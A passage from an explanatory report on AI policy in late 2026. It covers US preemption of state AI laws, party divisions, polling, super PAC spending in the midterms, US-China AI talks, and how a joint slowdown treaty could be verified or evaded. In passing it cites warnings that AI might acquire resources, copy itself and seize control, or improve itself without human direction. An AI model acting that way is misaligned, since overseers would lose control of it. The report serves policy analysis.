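A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump's order relies on lawsuits and pressure over federal funding. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, reported in January that the Justice Department had met his 30-day deadline to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states. Federal lawyers can argue that a state law interferes with commerce between states, which the Constitution leaves to Congress, but a judge has to agree.

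The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House subcommittee that month that small developers could not keep up with different rules in every state. He favoured rules for particular uses of AI, with the Food and Drug Administration overseeing medical tools, for example. He could not say which state laws would count as "onerous", but said the order would not affect lawful state measures on child safety, state purchasing, or AI computing and data infrastructure. These exemptions cover restrictions on data centres but not SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so the order leaves states some control over computing power while threatening their control over models.

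In March 2026 the White House published a nonbinding legislative framework. It recommended that Congress override burdensome state AI laws, keep states from regulating AI development, and create no new federal AI regulator. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s unified approach is the right AI regulatory path* supported the framework as the only sensible approach during an "AI arms race against China". One national rule would be easier for companies to follow than 50 different ones. But if Congress adopted the framework as written, states would lose the power to limit the pace of development, and no federal agency would gain it.

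Congress had not adopted general preemption by early December 2026, and both state laws still stood. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said at the January hearing that there should be a "federal lane" and a "state lane", and that the federal government should define its lane first.

### Divisions within both parties

Democrats generally favour stricter rules than Republicans, but each party is also divided, according to *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026).

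Trump's Republican supporters include Silicon Valley investors who want as little regulation as possible and populists who distrust the technology companies. The populists lost an argument over AI testing in May, as Kahn (2026) describes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had urged him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. Days later, Trump postponed even the voluntary testing order after Sacks and others from the technology industry lobbied against it.

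The populists do not necessarily want a slowdown. Humans First, the conservative group that organised the letter, opposes blanket moratoriums on data centres and wants local communities to decide. Its chairwoman, Amy Kremer, told Fox News that she wanted guardrails for children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race".

Among Democrats, Sanders wants a pause and Van Hollen wants a ban on recursive self-improvement. Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, has criticised Trump for dismissing safety concerns. Giella reports that Schumer's spokesperson promised comprehensive legislation on AI's serious risks "while keeping America at the forefront of innovation". The promised legislation is closer to the duty-of-care proposal than to a slowdown, although Schumer has not published the details.

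### What voters want

Voters strongly support safety rules, but there is less evidence that they want a slowdown. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters released on 22 May 2026, 79% wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and Kahn's article gives neither the poll's sample size nor its exact wording. It is also easy to agree that the government should block a dangerous model when the question mentions no drawbacks.

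In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Most people seemed willing to accept slower progress as a side effect of safety rules, but they might feel differently about a law whose purpose was to slow AI down. The survey also predates the agent attacks of 2026.

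Recent polls measure opinion on data centres more than on frontier models. In a Fox News poll in July 2026, 70% of registered voters opposed building AI data centres in their area and 30% supported it. This is weak evidence of their views on frontier models, because a voter can oppose a local data centre over electricity bills and still want the United States to develop AI quickly.

More than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to an NBC exit poll cited in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). The poll does not separate AI safety from data centres or show which policies voters wanted.

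### The midterm elections and the industry's money

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took seven Senate seats from Republicans to reach at least 54, and the Associated Press estimated that they would hold about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Hickenlooper later wrote that they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats.

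Opposition to data centres helped Democrats in some important races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. However, Mesa credits the Democrats' recovery to Trump's erratic leadership and strong candidates, so their victory is not a clear mandate for any AI policy.

AI companies and investors had tried to influence the result through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. These groups spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors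 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

The AI groups' biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future, an industry group opposed to regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act and one of the best-known supporters of AI regulation. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Together that was almost 30% of the AI groups' total spending. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

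In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans supported by either network in the closest races also lost. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

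Members of Congress now have less reason to fear that the industry will end their careers if they vote for regulation. But Public First lost its most expensive race too, so the results do not show that campaigning for safety rules wins elections.

### What the new Congress could pass

By early December Congress had not passed any of the main AI safety proposals. Bills that have not become law by 3 January 2027 lapse with the old Congress, so Lieu and Moran would have to reintroduce the Kill Switch Act. The same applies to the bill by Adam Schiff and Jim Banks that would give companies a narrow antitrust waiver for agreeing to slow down.

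Van Hollen made AI a central issue in his challenge to Schumer for the Senate Democratic leadership. He complained that "the Senate moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI, and called for mandatory safeguards and liability for AI companies (Popli's *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (2026)). Schumer won on 1 December, and both men said they were ready to work together (ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026)). Schumer's victory makes a ban on recursive self-improvement less likely to become the party's top priority, though Van Hollen can still propose one.

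Democrats are also debating how to act quickly. Hickenlooper suggested a select committee on AI with its own powers and resources, while Van Hollen preferred a bipartisan joint committee. Hickok and Rotenberg want the work done in public, because Schumer held much of the Senate's 2023 inquiry into AI in private.

A slowdown law would be much harder to pass than the election results suggest. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats with 54 to 56 seats would need at least four to six Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill and everyone voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if all the Democrats agreed, they would need 11 to 13 Republican senators and about 35 Republican representatives. Hawley, Moran and Banks have supported AI safety bills, but they might not vote for a compulsory limit on the pace of development, let alone to override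 a veto.

A bargain on preemption is more plausible, because Republicans want a single national rule and Democrats want enforceable safety standards. The duty-of-care draft already combined the two. For supporters of a slowdown, the risk is that Congress will neither limit the pace of development nor let states limit it.

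## Whether a joint slowdown with China could be agreed and checked

If China slowed down as much as the United States, the American lead would not shrink, and the government would lose its main objection to a slowdown. Trump and Johnson assume that China would keep going. Chinese leaders have never said whether they would accept a joint slowdown, and Trump has not offered them one. Even if both governments agreed, each would need to know that the other was complying. Inspectors could probably check a limit on the largest training runs, but would find it much harder to detect small hidden sites and improvements to existing models.

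### What the Chinese government says

Xi Jinping talks about AI risk more readily than Trump does. On 19 November 2026 he told Trump that their countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to the state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July.

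China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. A second version, published a year later, made preventing a loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance and doesn't limit the pace of development, but China also has binding rules. Since August 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. The assessment is largely about the content a model may produce, but it shows that the Chinese government can delay its companies' public releases.

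Other evidence suggests that Beijing does not want strict rules. In September 2026 China backed an American-led G20 framework for light regulation, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). China may have done so partly as a courtesy, since Xi was due in Washington a few weeks later.

On 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun commented on the American slowdown debate in response to Amodei's plan, which would keep the United States ahead and advanced chips out of China. Guo criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development, as quoted in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. He did not say how China would respond to a proposal with equal terms.

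State media were more hostile. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, quoted analysts who saw both the slowdown and Trump's opposition to it as ways of containing China. One of them, Ma Jihua, said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The analysts do not speak for the government, but their suspicion has a basis, because if both countries slowed down equally, China would stay several months behind for as long as the agreement lasted. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access to better chips.

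The claim that China would never slow down is unproven. The Chinese government accepts that people could lose control of AI, a risk Trump denies, but it has not promised to restrain its companies. The most direct way to test the claim would be for the US to offer a joint slowdown.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials argued that the US government would also learn about China's progress and weaknesses from such talks, according to Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

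On 20 September, before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of it, Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). According to ifeng, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Fox News that weekend that the main purpose of talking to Xi was to avoid shared risks and that he expected a productive conversation.

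The risks Kratsios meant were probably accidents and misuse that could hurt both countries. He did not list them, but Bessent's talks that weekend covered rogue agents and attacks by terrorists and other groups. Kratsios does not seem to have meant the pace of development, since he said in the same interview that a worried company could simply stop.

At the summit, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, to meet again by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said both sides would use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), says "AI" throughout. A treaty would need agreement on definitions much harder to settle than a name, such as what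 counts as a frontier model.

China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

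Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is broader than the understanding Xi reached with Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, the Chinese account in Xiong does not mention a military agreement. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

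None of these steps limits AI development, but they could help with a later agreement, which would require common tests for dangerous models and a way for the two governments to raise suspected violations. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis comes.

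### How inspectors could check an agreement

Suppose the two countries agreed that no company may start a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations without a joint safety review. Checking compliance would take four steps.

Under a joint slowdown, the United States and China could each give the other a list of its large data centres, with the number and type of chips in each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025, would require countries to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each government could check the other's list against satellite images, electricity records and its own intelligence. A site with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 140 megawatts including cooling, so it needs large substations and cooling equipment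 that are hard to hide. A site with 1,000 H100s needs only 1.4 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary commercial building.

**Tracking chips.** Inspectors would record each advanced chip when it left the factory and follow it to a declared site. A chip can also help prove its location by answering a message from a trusted server with a reply signed with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply reaches the server within ten milliseconds of its message, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. Nvidia had built optional location software by December 2025, according to Reuters. But many chips in China are smuggled or Chinese-made, and Washington has no full record of them. Beijing would have to declare them and let inspectors into its chip factories.

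Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a register. They could also visit suspicious undeclared buildings. Nuclear inspectors have done similar work for decades, but no one has yet inspected AI chips under a treaty. Companies would worry about spies, and governments would be especially reluctant to admit foreigners to military data centres.

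**Confirming what the chips did.** This is technically the hardest step, because a chip that is training a forbidden model looks much the same from outside as one that is doing permitted work. One approach works as follows:

1. The data centre keeps a detailed record of its work and gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it changes if anyone alters the record later.
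2. The inspectors choose parts of the record at random.
3. A separate computer that both countries trust repeats those parts of the work inside the data centre.
4. The computer compares the results and tells the inspectors only whether they match and whether the work was permitted. The model and its data never leave the site.

The inspectors would have to repeat only a small part of the work. If 1% of the recorded work broke the rules, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The record would also have to be complete, and to check that, the inspectors would need devices that independently measure how much data enters and leaves the chips.

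Researchers have built parts of such a system. Checking is difficult partly because chips round numbers differently, so the same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) showed that a checker can allow for these differences when a model generates text. From 300 words or word fragments of output, the checker could reliably tell whether someone had secretly replaced a model with a compressed version. Checking a whole frontier training run would be a much bigger task.

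Future chips could do some of the checking. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes enforcing agreed rules with a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that reveals tampering. Some existing chips can already certify which software they are running, but a determined owner may be able to forge the certificate. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to steal the keys behind such certificates. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a country cheating on a treaty would have.

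| Method | How far it has come | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | In use | Misses small sites |
| Chip registers and location checks | Location software exists, but no complete register | Misses smuggled and undeclared chips |
| Site inspections | Routine in nuclear arms control, untried for AI treaties | Exposes sensitive sites to foreigners |
| Repeating samples of the work | Prototypes for parts of the task | Needs a complete record |
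| Rule-enforcing chips | Mostly designs | Would take years to replace existing chips |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues at RAND, argued that countries could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of checks, including chip features, attached monitoring devices, and programmes that protect whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. But some of the technology did not exist yet, and nobody had thoroughly tested the rest against a determined attacker.

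### How a country could cheat

A hidden data centre does not have to be very large. At typical efficiency, 10,000 H100s could complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just under ten months. They would draw about 14 megawatts, a tenth as much as the 100,000-chip site. That number of chips equals 1.5% of Epoch AI's middle estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Building such a site would still leave traces, such as purchases and power connections, and would involve hundreds of people who could reveal it. A country could also spread the work over many small sites, although that makes training slower and more complicated.

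Better algorithms make a secret training site easier to hide every year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, after two years a country could train an equally capable model with an eighth as many chips, so the hidden site would shrink from 10,000 chips to 1,250. The treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, which would then cover more and more harmless projects.

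The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban some research into better algorithms. Such a ban is much harder to check than a limit on chips, because a few people can develop an important idea on ordinary computers. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might uncover a large secret programme, but probably not a small one.

Work on existing models may be the biggest gap. In reinforcement learning, a model spends most of its time producing answers, which looks much like serving customers. Inspectors could distinguish the two by regularly checking whether the model's parameters had changed. But developers can make a model more useful without changing its parameters, by giving it better tools or longer to think, and they can use it to do AI research. An agreement meant to slow recursive self-improvement would therefore have to cover how companies use their best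 models internally as well as how they train new ones. It could do little about open-weight models that companies had already published.

### What arms control suggests

Supporters of a joint slowdown point out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons while deeply distrusting each other. Their first agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, relied on satellites to detect cheating. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles added inspections on the ground, and each country kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. To sign these treaties, each government had to believe that it would discover serious cheating in time to respond, and that an unlimited arms race would be worse.

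Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concluded that, with enough preparation, the challenges of checking AI agreements might be no greater than those nuclear inspectors had already managed. The preparations include developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and setting up a limited inspection system early so that governments can expand it in an emergency.

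Sceptics also have a strong precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. AI resembles biology in that the same equipment has harmless and dangerous uses, and a small team can hide important work. Private companies also do most frontier AI development, and they would have to open their most valuable secrets to inspection. SALT I, the 1972 US-Soviet arms agreement, took two and a half years to negotiate, a long time when AI companies release new models every few weeks.

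The gains from cheating could also be greater than under nuclear arms control. A few extra missiles would not have overturned the nuclear balance, but someone who expects the first superintelligence to bring decisive power may think a single hidden project could secure it. Katzke and Futerman argue, however, that the same belief also makes an unrestricted race more dangerous.

The kind of AI treaty most needed depends on the danger it is meant to address. Large data centres are relatively easy to monitor, and limiting them could soon slow the most expensive frontier projects. Such a limit would be much less useful once dangerous models became cheap to build. Supporters see this as a reason to start with data centres and chips now instead of waiting for a perfect system.

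### Whether the United States needs a lead to bargain

Many people who might accept an agreement with China want the United States to negotiate from a strong position. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted a healthy American lead before Washington set up an international safety regime. Bessent also wants the United States to stay ahead, but he does not present that lead as a way to get a slowdown.

A lead gives the United States time to detect cheating. Suppose American companies stop frontier development while they are 7.5 months ahead, and China secretly continues at full speed. If inspectors discover this after three months, the United States is still 4.5 months ahead. China has no such margin, since it would fall further behind if American companies cheated, so it would have reason to demand especially strict inspections of the United States.

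The history of nuclear arms control offers mixed evidence on whether bargaining from strength works. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries reached their first strategic arms agreement after Soviet forces had grown to roughly match American ones. But the Soviet Union agreed to give up its intermediate-range missiles in 1987, four years after NATO began deploying its own in Europe.

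A large lead could therefore make an agreement safer for Washington but less attractive to Beijing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, too, the side that is behind becomes less willing to pause as the gap grows. Washington could make up for this by offering China something it lacks, such as more chip sales to sites that accept inspections and location checks, and could stop the sales if China broke the rules. But China has recently held back approved American chips, so the offer might have little appeal.

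### Britain's Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a wider set of principles. On 30 November 2026 he proposed a "Manchester Compact" that calls for human ability to intervene in advanced AI systems, incident reporting by companies, and independent safety checks (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but the compact does not propose limiting the pace of development.

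Britain hopes to begin with an agreement on technical standards for advanced AI, according to a Politico analysis retold by the Greek news site Enikos. The analysis calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" and lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements inside the British government. Andy Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Beijing may doubt this because Britain is also building an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*).

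The US government had voiced its opposition to global AI rules before Burnham named the compact. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected a global framework for governing AI and told governments to treat the technology as an opportunity (Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). At the Shenzhen summit, 11 days before Burnham's announcement, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes.

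Washington might still accept a voluntary compact. Trump has signed an accord with American companies that promises outside assessments, and Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military decisions. China has endorsed human control of AI in general terms. Both governments could therefore sign a statement of principles without slowing AI development. The compact would do more for a future slowdown if it created a shared definition of a serious incident or let independent experts test models in both countries, because inspectors would need both the definition and the access.
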